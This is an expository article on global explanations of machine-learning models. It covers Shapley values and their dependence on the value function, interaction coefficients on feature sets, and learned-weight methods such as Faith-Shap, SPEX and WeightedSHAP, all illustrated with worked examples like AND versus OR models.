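# Learned weights on sets of features and the Shapley value: what a global explanation of a model can claim

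## Background: feature importance, the Shapley value and what it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning model takes in a list of measurements, called features, and returns a prediction. A model of disease risk might use age, blood pressure and the presence of a cough to predict the probability of falling ill within ten years. People can read a very simple model directly, but not a thousand decision trees or a large neural network, so researchers have built methods that explain such models from the outside. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model rated a particular patient as high-risk. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole data distribution, meaning the whole population of inputs it receives. It usually gives each feature a score and ranks them, for example with age first and blood pressure second.

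The most common way to compute importance scores uses the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. It gives each feature one number. Several newer methods instead use an algorithm to learn weights for sets of features from data. People tend to read both kinds of number as the degree to which the model relies on a feature. Whether they are right depends on what "relies" means and on choices that a bar chart of the scores does not show.

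### Why one feature's effect depends on the others

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model with two features, fever and cough. The model returns a risk of 80 for a patient who has both and roughly zero for everyone else. If the four possible kinds of patient are equally common, the average risk is 20. A cough adds 80 points for a patient with a fever and nothing for a patient without one. Both figures are correct, so any single number for "the effect of the cough" has to combine them in some way.

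A feature set, or coalition, is any subset of the features that the analyst treats as present while treating the rest as absent. A value function assigns a number, v(S), to each feature set S. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change in v when i joins the set, v(S with i) minus v(S). In a plain weighted sum, with a fixed stand-in for absent features, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every set, so its contribution is unambiguous. In most models worth explaining, the marginal contribution depends on which other features are present.

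### The value function and the choices behind it

A model trained on ten features needs ten inputs. It can't accept "blood pressure unknown" as an input, so the analyst has to invent a way to represent the missing value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices define each one: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it measures as features are removed, and how it summarizes the results as scores. The first two choices make up the value function, and the Shapley value is one option for the third.

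The behaviour can be the prediction, and then v(S) is what the model would output for this patient if only the features in S were known. It can also be the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, and then v(S) rises as the model gets more accurate. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster computation, lists three choices in current use: the expected prediction, the variance of the output and the prediction loss. These have different units and are used to answer different questions.

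For removal there are four main options.

- The analyst replaces each absent feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero, the average, or a grey pixel in an image.
- The analyst keeps the present features as they are, fills in the absent ones from randomly chosen rows of the dataset, and averages the predictions. This draws on the marginal distribution. It ignores correlations, so it can ask the model about a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.
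- The analyst fills in the absent features only from cases that match this one on the present features. This draws on the conditional distribution. The made-up cases stay realistic, but the distribution is hard to estimate.
- The analyst trains a new model for every feature set. The scores then describe a family of models, and most of that family will never make a real prediction.

The choice between conditional and marginal removal can determine whether a feature appears in the explanation. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model with two inputs, x and y, that returns y² and does not use x. Almost every case in the data is (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The case to explain is a very rare one, (5,5), where the output is 25, so the Shapley values divide a difference of about 22.5 between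 x and y. Under conditional removal, x gets half of this, 11.25, because learning that either input is 5 is enough to identify the rare case. Marginal removal gives the full 22.5 to y and zero to x.

The same thing happened on real data when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure set the coefficients of seven of the ten features to zero. Conditional removal still gave those seven features non-zero scores, while using a fixed reference value gave them scores of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that a tiny amount of noise in the data made the conditional scores of all ten features identical, because the noise made every measurement unique, so any one of them could identify the patient. Smoothing the data helps, but someone has to choose how much to smooth it.

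*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the application. Marginal removal is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional removal is "true to the data" because it preserves the correlations among inputs. This seems correct, but it requires analysts to know which version they have, which is harder than it sounds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined the popular SHAP scores (for "Shapley additive explanations") with conditional removal, then estimated them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal removal. Marginal removal is also the default in the SHAP software, according to Covert and colleagues. The two versions agree only when the features are mutually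 independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and in medical or financial data they almost never are. The question is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the step from a model to a value function "a source of controversy".

The phrase "the Shapley value of blood pressure" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which behaviour v measures and what happens to the absent features.

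### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Once v is fixed, the calculation is mechanical. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives, and average over all possible orders. The same number comes out of a calculation by set size. Take a feature's marginal contributions to all sets of a given size, average them, and then average the results over all sizes, giving each size equal weight. With d features:

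φᵢ = (1/d) × the sum, for k = 0 to d − 1, of the mean of [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all sets S of k other features

Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so in practice software estimates the Shapley value from a sample of them. For decision trees, however, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast algorithm that computes it exactly.

Shapley justified this average by listing properties that a fair division ought to have and proving that only one rule has them all. Efficiency, also called completeness, requires the scores to add up to v(all features) minus v(no features). Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make equal contributions to every set. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires that when two value functions are added, their scores add too. Lundberg and Lee applied a version of this result to machine learning,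 and it is much of the reason the method is popular.

For any one v, the uniqueness theorem holds and is informative, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a bit far in saying that the existence of so many Shapley values makes it "meaningless". But the theorem does not help in choosing v, and its axioms are conditions on v, which is a different function from the model. For example, the model does not read feature x, so x is a dummy in the model. Under conditional removal, x changes v, so it is not a dummy in v, and the dummy axiom does not require it to get zero credit.

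### Two different models with the same scores

Even after v is chosen, a single number per feature leaves out a lot about the model. For example, consider two models that each take two on/off features, x₁ and x₂. We want to explain each model's output when both features are on, and we set absent features to 0. The AND model returns x₁·x₂, which is 1 only if both features are on. The OR model returns x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which is 1 if at least one is on.

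| Features present | v for AND | v for OR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND model, x₁ adds 0 when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives after x₂, so its average is 1/2. In the OR model, it adds 1 when it arrives first and 0 when it arrives after x₂, so its average is again 1/2. The same is true of x₂, so both features score 1/2 in both models.

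Yet they behave quite differently. Suppose the output is approval of a loan, x₁ is a steady income and x₂ is a guarantor. Under AND, an applicant who loses the guarantor loses the loan. Under OR, nothing happens. Cruder scores would separate the two models at once: removing one feature from the full set gives 1 and 1 for AND, and 0 and 0 for OR. But these scores add up to 2 and to 0, when the total to explain is 1. Efficiency comes at the price of averaging over contexts, and the average discards the difference between "needed together" and "either will do". (That difference is the interaction coefficient of the pair, the part of v that belongs to the two features jointly: +1 for AND and −1 for OR.)

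Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explainable AI for Trees* that the features in an AND should get equal credit, which is hard to fault as a rule for dividing credit. In an experiment in the 2018 paper with the fever and cough model, 34 people recruited online saw the model, learned that a patient's risk had gone from 20 to 80, and were told to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. But the model was an AND, so nobody had to tell an AND from an OR. The experiment supports dividing the credit equally if it must be divided, but it is weak evidence that the divided scores describe the model well.

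The loss gets worse with more features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers models that output the product of d independent features, each with mean zero. Each feature then gets exactly 1/d of the output, whatever its value.

### From one prediction to a whole dataset

Everything so far concerns a single input, and there are two usual routes from there to a global score.

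One way to get a global score for each feature is to compute its SHAP scores for every row of a dataset, drop the signs, and average. This gives the mean absolute SHAP value, which is usually shown as a bar chart. If the signs were kept, the scores would cancel, because each row's scores add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, and those differences sum to zero over the dataset. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, which averages to exactly zero. Dropping the signs prevents this, but the global scores no longer satisfy efficiency, meaning that they don't add up to a difference in v. They also combine how often a feature matters with how much it matters. Lundberg and colleagues note, for a mortality model of 14,407 people, that a feature with a low global score can matter enormously for a few of them.

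The other approach applies the Shapley value to predictive performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call the mean absolute SHAP value a heuristic and propose SAGE ("Shapley additive global importance") as an alternative. In SAGE, v(S) is how much lower the model's expected loss is when it has only the features in S than when it always predicts the average. The scores add up to the model's total predictive power, and they can be negative.

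A feature can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and a negative SAGE score. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The true answer is x₁, but a badly trained model predicts x₁ + x₂. Both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, since they move the output equally. Under squared error, the average prediction, 0, has a loss of 1. The loss is 0 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone, and 1 with both, so the SAGE scores are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both sets of scores are correct, because mean absolute SHAP values measure how much each feature moves the output, while SAGE scores measure how much it improves the model's accuracy.

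Loss-based scores are useful for finding faults. In a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the loss attributed to the "room 6" feature jumped when the swap occurred.

On three datasets, SAGE measured the predictive power of features no better than a simple permutation test. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and checked how closely the summed scores of the included features tracked performance. The correlation for SAGE was 0.99 on bank-marketing data, 0.86 on breast-cancer data and only 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. The permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much performance drops, had the same correlations to two decimal places.

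Neither mean absolute SHAP nor SAGE distinguishes AND from OR. If all four input combinations are equally common and the analyst uses marginal removal, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for each feature in both models. If each model also predicts its target perfectly, SAGE with squared error gives each feature 3/32 in both models. The scores match because OR is AND with every input and the output flipped, and neither score changes under that flip.

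### Four claims that a score might support

When someone reports that a feature has a score of 0.3, there are at least four things they could mean.

The most modest interpretation of a Shapley value of 0.3 is that it is the feature's average marginal contribution under the stated value function v. If the computation was accurate, this is true by definition. An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports the model's own computation or behaviour in a stated respect. This interpretation is faithful to v in that narrow sense, and it makes no further claim.

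A stronger claim is that the output depends on the feature, meaning that the prediction would change if the feature changed and the others stayed fixed. With marginal removal and exact computation, a non-zero score shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, but not that the feature matters at the input in question. In the OR model at (1,1), for example, x₁ scores 1/2, but switching it off does not change the output. With conditional removal, a non-zero score does not even show that the model uses the feature, as the earlier example with the unused feature x showed.

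The choice between marginal and conditional removal matters in an audit. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their race, and the two are correlated. Marginal removal gives race a score of zero. Covert and colleagues caution about this result because the postcode may act as a proxy for race. Conditional removal can give race a substantial score, and Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor may then conclude that the model is sensitive to a feature it does not use. Both worries are reasonable. The auditor has to decide whether to ask which inputs the model uses or what information reaches it through them.

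Another claim is that the model would be less accurate without the feature. "Without" can mean that the same model is used with the feature withheld, or that a new model is trained without it. If a dataset contains two identical copies of an informative feature, a new model trained without one of them is just as accurate. SAGE in its conditional form still gives both copies the same score, which may be large. Anyone planning to drop a costly medical test needs to know how accurate a retrained model would be, which a SAGE score does not measure.

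The most ambitious claim is about the world, for example that blood pressure is associated with death, or causes it. SAGE scores can support a claim about association if the model is the best possible predictor and the analyst uses conditional removal with a suitable loss. The scores are then averages of how much information each feature carries about the outcome, given various sets of other features. This interpretation fails with marginal removal, which Covert and colleagues themselves use in practice because it is easier to compute.

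An accurate explanation of a model can also misdescribe the outcome when the model is not the best possible. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and fitted a linear model to it. As they made the true relationship more curved, the linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features, so even a perfect explanation of that model would give a false account of the outcome. Causal claims are harder still to justify. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, which studies rarely state and which rarely hold.

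A model's "reliance" on a feature can mean that its output changes with the feature or that its accuracy falls without it, so the term is clear only when writers specify which meaning they intend.

### Where learned weights come in

The Shapley formula fixes every weight in advance and counts all set sizes equally, whatever the data. Researchers have put learned weights in three different places, and there is no standard method called "learned weights on sets of features". Some fit coefficients to sets of features, such as one for fever, one for cough and one for the pair {fever, cough}, so that the coefficients add up to the model's output. Others keep the marginal contributions and learn the context weights, which set how much a contribution counts depending on the size of the set the feature joins. A third approach changes the model itself so that it computes a separate output from each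 of several groups of features and combines the outputs using a score for each group.

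## Coefficients on feature sets: the mathematics that links them to the Shapley value

Coefficients on feature sets have an exact relation to the Shapley value, so we can identify what information about a value function the Shapley value preserves and what it loses.

### How the coefficients rebuild the value function

The interaction coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. The calculation begins with the empty set, whose coefficient is simply v(no features), and works upwards through larger sets. At each set, subtract the coefficients of all its smaller subsets from v(S). What remains is m(S). For one feature and for a pair, this gives:

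m(1) = v(1) − v(none)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The general formula goes by the name of inclusion and exclusion. With |S| for the number of features in S:

m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call them Möbius coefficients. Adding them up again returns the value function:

v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S

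This holds exactly for every feature set, because the calculation sets each coefficient to the amount still missing. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) point out in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that the theorem works in both directions. The list of coefficients and the value function therefore contain the same information.

The coefficients therefore depend on every choice behind v, even when the model and the patient stay the same. One example is the fever and cough model applied to a patient who has both symptoms. If the analyst fills in unknown symptoms from the population, v is 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with one known and 80 with both known. The baseline, the fever, the cough and the pair then each have a coefficient of 20. If the analyst instead treats an unknown symptom as absent, v is 80 with both symptoms known and 0 otherwise, so the pair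 has a coefficient of 80 and the other three have 0.

### The Shapley value as an equal split

When a feature joins a set, v changes by the coefficients that the feature completes. If cough joins {fever}, the change is the coefficient of cough plus the coefficient of the pair. Now let the features arrive in random order, as in the Shapley calculation. The coefficient m(T) enters the total when the last member of T arrives, and that member gets all the credit for it. Each member of T is equally likely to come last, so on average each gets m(T) divided by the size of T. This gives a second formula for the Shapley value:

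φᵢ = the sum of m(T) / |T| over all sets T that contain feature i

For the AND and OR models, with absent features set to 0 and both features on, the numbers are:

| | m(1) | m(2) | m(1,2) | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |

The coefficients separate two models that the Shapley value merges. In OR, the −1 corrects for counting the same approval twice. (A negative coefficient does not mean that the two features work against each other. It usually means overlap.)

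In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) also conclude from the formula that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions, if these have opposite signs and cancel. For example, in the model x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ with all three features on, x₁ gets 1/2 from the first term and −1/2 from the second, so its Shapley value is zero even though it appears in both terms.

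### Other ways to divide the coefficients

A set's coefficient can also be split unequally among its members. Any fixed proportions that are nonnegative and add up to 1 within each set give scores that add up to v(all features) minus v(no features), so the scores satisfy efficiency. Game theorists call the collection of all such rules the Harsanyi set. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) brings it into machine learning, along with the theorem that a rule in this set gives the Shapley value for every v only if it splits every coefficient equally.

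Coefficients on sets generalize the Shapley value in the sense that they determine it and every other score in the Harsanyi set. The d scores cannot determine the 2^d coefficients. Splitting the joint coefficient 70 to 30 in favour of x₁ gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.7 and 0.3 for AND. For OR the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, because the joint coefficient is negative and x₁ receives more of it. An unequal split therefore distinguishes the two models, but it arbitrarily favours one feature.

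Sometimes there is a reason to prefer an unequal split. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider a model that returns x₁ + x₂, where the two inputs are independent and have equal variance. A third feature, x₃, is not used by the model but is correlated with x₁. The value function is the share of the output's variance that the known features explain, so the explanation is global. If the correlation is 0.8, x₃ alone explains 32% of the variance, and its coefficient is 0.32. The pair {x₁, x₃} has a coefficient of −0.32, because x₃ adds no information once x₁ is known. The Shapley value splits this −0.32 equally between x₁ and x₃, which leaves x₃ with 0.16 even though the model doesn't use it. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives x₃ zero and x₁ and x₂ a half each, which amounts to assigning the whole −0.32 to x₃.

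Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that a rule for sharing credit cannot repair a badly chosen value function, and that the choice of v matters more. This is generally right, but the example with x₃ shows that it can be overstated. Here the sharing rule removes the score that conditional removal had given to x₃, a feature the model does not use. It can do so because v still contains the information that withholding x₃ from the full set does not lower the value.

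### From coefficients to functions of the features

So far each coefficient m(S) has been a number for one prediction. Repeating the calculation for every possible input makes m(S) a function of the features in S. The model is then a sum of such functions, which statisticians call a functional decomposition: a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair, and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this decomposition holds whenever v(all features) equals the model's output and v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. Both marginal and conditional removal satisfy these conditions.

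Functions describe a model globally without losing information to averaging. Suppose that the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common and that the analyst uses marginal removal. The AND and OR models then have identical curves for the single features, with each feature contributing +1/4 when it is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. The surface for the pair is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) in the AND model and −(x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) in the OR model. Plotting the surfaces shows this difference, but averaging their absolute values over the dataset, as with mean absolute SHAP values, gives 1/4 for the pair in both models.

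A generalized additive model is built as a sum of this kind, usually with curves for single features and perhaps a few surfaces for pairs. Its order is the size of the largest set that has its own function. To connect such models with explanations, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give a score to every set of up to n features. For every n, the scores add up to the prediction. With n = 1, they are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, pairs get their own scores, and a fixed formula spreads the larger interactions over the single features and pairs. With n equal to the number of features, there are no larger interactions to spread, so the scores are the interaction coefficients themselves.

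Their main guarantee is that if a model is additive with functions of at most n features, n-Shapley values return the functions of its decomposition exactly. This holds with marginal removal however strongly the features are correlated. With conditional removal, the guarantee requires independent features, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that it can fail otherwise. In particular, ordinary SHAP values with marginal removal completely describe a model without interactions, even if its curves are far from straight. When they trained such a model on census data about travel and ran the standard SHAP software on it, the scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

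For models with interactions, the practical difficulty is estimation. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose decomposition has only one large interaction. With three features in the interaction, the estimates became precise given enough samples. With seven, the researchers could detect the interaction reliably, but a precise estimate would have needed a prohibitive number of samples. Too few samples also produced smaller interactions that did not exist. An analyst who sees a modest coefficient on a pair should therefore ask how many samples were used to estimate it.

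A model with many large interactions is also not necessarily accurate or hard to explain. In the same study, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases, had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than an additive model. People can understand its decisions by looking at those cases.

### Keeping the number of coefficients down

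An exact decomposition has 2^d coefficients, compared with d Shapley values. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coefficients, too many to read, and with 100 features there are about 10³⁰, too many to compute. An analyst can shorten the list in two ways. Truncation keeps only the sets with at most k features, so 20 features with k = 2 need 211 coefficients (a constant, 20 singles and 190 pairs). Sparsity allows sets of any size but assumes that only a few have non-negligible coefficients. In either case, the analyst can evaluate v on a sample of feature sets and fit the remaining coefficients by least squares.

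Truncation needs care because dropping the coefficients on larger sets can badly distort the output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to a team's output, and each pair in the team subtracts 0.1 through friction. The full team therefore produces 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5, while one person alone produces 0. From pairs upward, the exact coefficients alternate in sign and grow in magnitude: 0 for each person, 1.9 for each pair, −3 for each trio, +4 for each group of four, and so on up to −11 for the whole team. This happens because the exception for people working alone affects the coefficient of every larger set. Keeping only the coefficients for singles and pairs would put the full team's output at 55 × 1.9 = 104.5 instead of 5.5.

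Faith-Shap avoids this by refitting the scores for the small sets. It uses weighted least squares to find scores for sets of up to k features whose sums are as close as possible to v. The weights are those that give the ordinary Shapley value when k = 1, and the fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among all fits of this type, only Faith-Shap satisfies Shapley's four axioms as extended to feature sets. In the example, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is close to how someone would describe the task in words.

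When friction rises to 0.2 per pair, a full team produces nothing, so every Shapley value is zero, although a team of five produces 3. The Shapley–Taylor index, an earlier way of scoring interactions, also gives zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, and adding these scores for a team of five gives about 2.8. The fit is poor only for people working alone, whose predicted output is 0.95 instead of 0.

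These scores approximate v, and "faithful" in the method's name means only that the approximation is close. Estimating them also takes relatively few model evaluations. On short film reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 to reach a set accuracy for the pair scores, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley–Taylor. On bank-marketing data, the figures were about 890 and 7,370. The scores can also be informative. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" had negative scores separately, but the pair had a strongly positive one.

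Truncation can also make ordinary Shapley values easier to estimate. In *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) assume that interactions above order k are zero, fit the rest to a sample of feature sets, and use the single-feature scores as the estimates. (The Choquet integral aggregates numbers using weights on sets.) With ten features and k = 2, the number of unknowns falls from 1,024 to about 55. The method provably returns the exact SHAP values once it has evaluated every set, but this guarantee holds only without truncation.

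Pelegrina and colleagues measured how limiting k affects accuracy on diabetes and red wine data, using a neural network and a random forest for each dataset. With k = 3, the estimates approached the exact SHAP values faster than those of Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling method. With k = 2, they were more accurate than Kernel SHAP for small samples but drifted away from the exact values as the sample grew. Pelegrina and colleagues attribute this to a model too rigid for the data, which seems right, because more samples reduce random error but not the error from interactions the analyst excluded in advance. On the wine data, the estimates for k = 3 also drifted slightly.

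### Sparse methods for large inputs

A language model may read hundreds of words at once, which makes even a list of all sets of three features too long. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on sparsity instead and handles inputs of about 1,000 features. Here a feature is a word, a sentence or an image patch, and the analyst removes it by replacing it with a mask. The method explains one input at a time.

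In SPEX, Kang and colleagues estimate Fourier coefficients, which describe v as a sum of patterns, each of which flips sign whenever a feature in its set is switched on or off. Estimating the interaction coefficients directly can magnify small errors in v. The coefficient of a ten-feature set adds and subtracts 1,024 values of v, so independent errors in those values produce an error about 32 times as large in the coefficient. Errors do not grow in the Fourier coefficients, and simple formulas then convert these into interaction coefficients or Shapley values.

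The conversion formula for the Shapley value uses only the Fourier coefficients of sets with an odd number of features. This is another way to see why the Shapley value doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Both models have a Fourier coefficient of −1/4 for each single feature. They differ only in the constant (1/4 for AND, 3/4 for OR) and the coefficient of the pair (+1/4 for AND, −1/4 for OR), which the formula doesn't use.

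SPEX uses the theory of error-correcting codes to find the few large coefficients among 2^1000 possibilities. It chooses the masks so that the model's outputs can be combined into sums, each mixing many coefficients. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, shifting the masks changes the sign of that sum in a pattern that identifies the feature set. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search. For 100 features, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

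Kang and colleagues judged the result by how well it predicted the model's output under new random masks. It did up to 20% better than scores for single features. On questions that require facts from several sentences, they also compared the interactions with human annotations. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The method can fail if the model's behaviour is not sparse, and the paper offers no theoretical analysis of when it succeeds.

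Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a set has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets with one feature fewer usually do too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this was true of more than 80% of those smaller sets. Decision trees, which add one feature at a time, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX therefore trains a collection of trees to predict the model's output under random masks, then calculates the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full list.

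Because of this design, the trees did badly in simulations with sparse interactions that did not come in families. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that when the trees imitate the model poorly, we may learn little about the model from the interactions.

They report that SHAP scores can predict the output under random masks worse than a constant would. This is a failure for anyone who wants to predict such outputs by adding up SHAP scores, but the scores were not fitted for that use. Random masks hide about half of the features, while the least-squares fit behind the Shapley value gives most weight to very small and very large sets.

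Butler and colleagues ran a more practical test with a global value function. They treated the attention heads of a language model (components that pass information between words) as the features, and let v be the model's accuracy on history questions with only some heads switched on. They then removed heads according to the fitted coefficients. The pruned models were consistently more accurate on new questions than models pruned with single-feature scores, so knowing which heads can substitute for each other was evidently useful for pruning.

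### Changing the scale of the value function

All these methods treat an interaction as a fact about v that an explanation should report. *Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) suggests that many interactions are artefacts of the scale on which the analyst measures v.

Suppose that two independent tests each detect a fault with probability 0.9. Together they detect it with probability 0.99, so the pair has an interaction coefficient of 0.99 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.81. If we instead measure performance by the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability of missing the fault, each test scores 1 and the two together score 2, so the same pair has an interaction coefficient of 0.

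Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression looks for such a scale automatically by learning an increasing function T and one score γᵢ per feature, so that T(v(S)) is as close as possible to the sum of the scores of the features in S. The user limits how many features may have non-zero scores. The algorithm alternates between updating T and updating the scores. A theorem guarantees that, for a given T and from any starting point, updating the scores never increases the error, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best solution.

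In simulations with ten features, the method recovered six different transformations closely. It identified the relevant features perfectly at low noise, but found only 62% of them with 25 features and the highest noise. She also found that irrelevant or correlated features were enough to make a common measure of predictive performance non-additive.

The tests on four real datasets are harder to interpret. On housing data, She replaced one measure of performance with an increasing function of it. The ordinary Shapley values changed a great deal, and a minor feature became the leading one, while the new scores barely moved. But the method is designed to ignore increasing transformations, because it uses v only to rank the feature sets. The stability therefore follows from the design and doesn't show that the scores are right. On prostate-cancer data, the new method gave almost nothing to a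 feature that ordinary Shapley values ranked third. She takes this as a correction, because standard selection procedures also discard the feature. But those procedures test whether a feature helps once the others are present, and a feature that fails this test can still contribute to smaller sets.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale. In the AND model, each feature alone adds nothing, so both scores must be zero, and no increasing function can turn 0 + 0 into the value of the pair. The OR model has a similar problem. A learned scale can remove interactions that come from saturation or from an awkward choice of unit, but not those where both features are needed or where either one is enough.

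### What an exact decomposition proves

A complete list of interaction coefficients determines the value of every feature set, and therefore every score that can be calculated from v. The Shapley value is one such score. Gevaert and Saeys show that a wide range of methods based on removing features, including the permutation test, can also be calculated from such a decomposition.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a model as a sum of functions on feature sets is the exact decomposition for some value function. Exactness is therefore no reason to prefer one decomposition over another, or to think that it has found the model's real structure. In the earlier y² example, marginal removal assigns the whole 22.5 to y, while conditional removal assigns 22.5 to x, 22.5 to y and −22.5 to the pair. Both lists reproduce their own v exactly, but in the second, x has as large a coefficient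 as y even though the model never uses x.

Coefficients computed from a global value function can also fail to separate AND from OR, a distinction they were supposed to preserve. In the earlier SAGE comparison, both models have a v of 0 with no features, 1/16 with either feature alone and 3/16 with both. Both therefore have coefficients of 1/16 for each feature and 1/16 for the pair. In the loan example, an applicant with both features cannot learn from these coefficients whether losing the guarantor would mean losing the loan.

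## Context weights learned from data: WeightedSHAP and related methods

A full list of interaction coefficients is often too long to use. An analyst who wants to keep one score per feature can instead change the weights in the average that defines the Shapley value, and can learn the new weights from data.

That average runs over contexts, the sets of other features already present when a feature is added. Let Δₖ(i) be the mean marginal contribution of feature i over all contexts of k features. With d features, k runs from 0 to d − 1, so every feature has a profile of d numbers. In the earlier AND model, each feature's profile is (0, 1), and in the OR model it is (1, 0). The Shapley value is the plain average of the profile, so it is 1/2 in both models.

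### Semivalues and the price of efficiency

A semivalue is a weighted average of the profile:

φᵢ = the sum, for k = 0 to d − 1, of wₖ × Δₖ(i)

The context weights wₖ are nonnegative, add up to 1 and are the same for every feature. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes the weighting as sampling. A context size is drawn according to the weights, then a random context of that size, and the semivalue is the expected change in v when the feature joins that context. Several familiar scores differ only in their weights.

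| Score | Context weights | Each feature in AND | Each feature in OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on its own | all on the empty context | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | equal for every size | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | equal for every single context | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | all on the full context | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree here only because the models are small. With 20 features, a feature can be added to 524,288 different contexts, and about 35% of these contain nine or ten features. The Banzhaf value therefore puts about 35% of its weight on contexts of those two sizes, while the Shapley value puts 10% on them.

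Of all these scores, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency. The interaction coefficient m(T) counts towards a member's score whenever the other members of T are already in the context. A semivalue therefore multiplies m(T) by the probability that they are, which is the same for each member. If T has t members, their shares add up to the whole coefficient only when each share is 1/t, and this can hold for every t only if all context sizes have equal weight. Under Banzhaf weights, each member of a trio gets a quarter of the trio's coefficient, so the shares add up to only three quarters of it. Leave-one-out gives each member the whole coefficient, so the shares add up to three times the coefficient.

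Dropping the efficiency requirement, that scores add up to a particular total, allows weights other than Shapley's. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) argues that little is lost, because people mostly use the scores to rank features, and multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. A ranking therefore doesn't need a particular total, but new weights can change the ranking as well as the total, so this argument does not show that they are harmless.

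### Weights on orders instead of sizes

A method can also keep efficiency and give up symmetry by adding features one at a time, as in the Shapley calculation, but weighting some orders more than others. The result is called a random-order value. *Beyond Shapley Values* calls the set of all such values the Weber set, after the game theorist Robert Weber. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates his theorem that these are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom and monotonicity (a feature that never lowers v cannot get a negative score). In each order, the coefficient m(T) goes to the member of T that arrives last, so the weights on the orders determine how each coefficient is split. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, so it is the only rule that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

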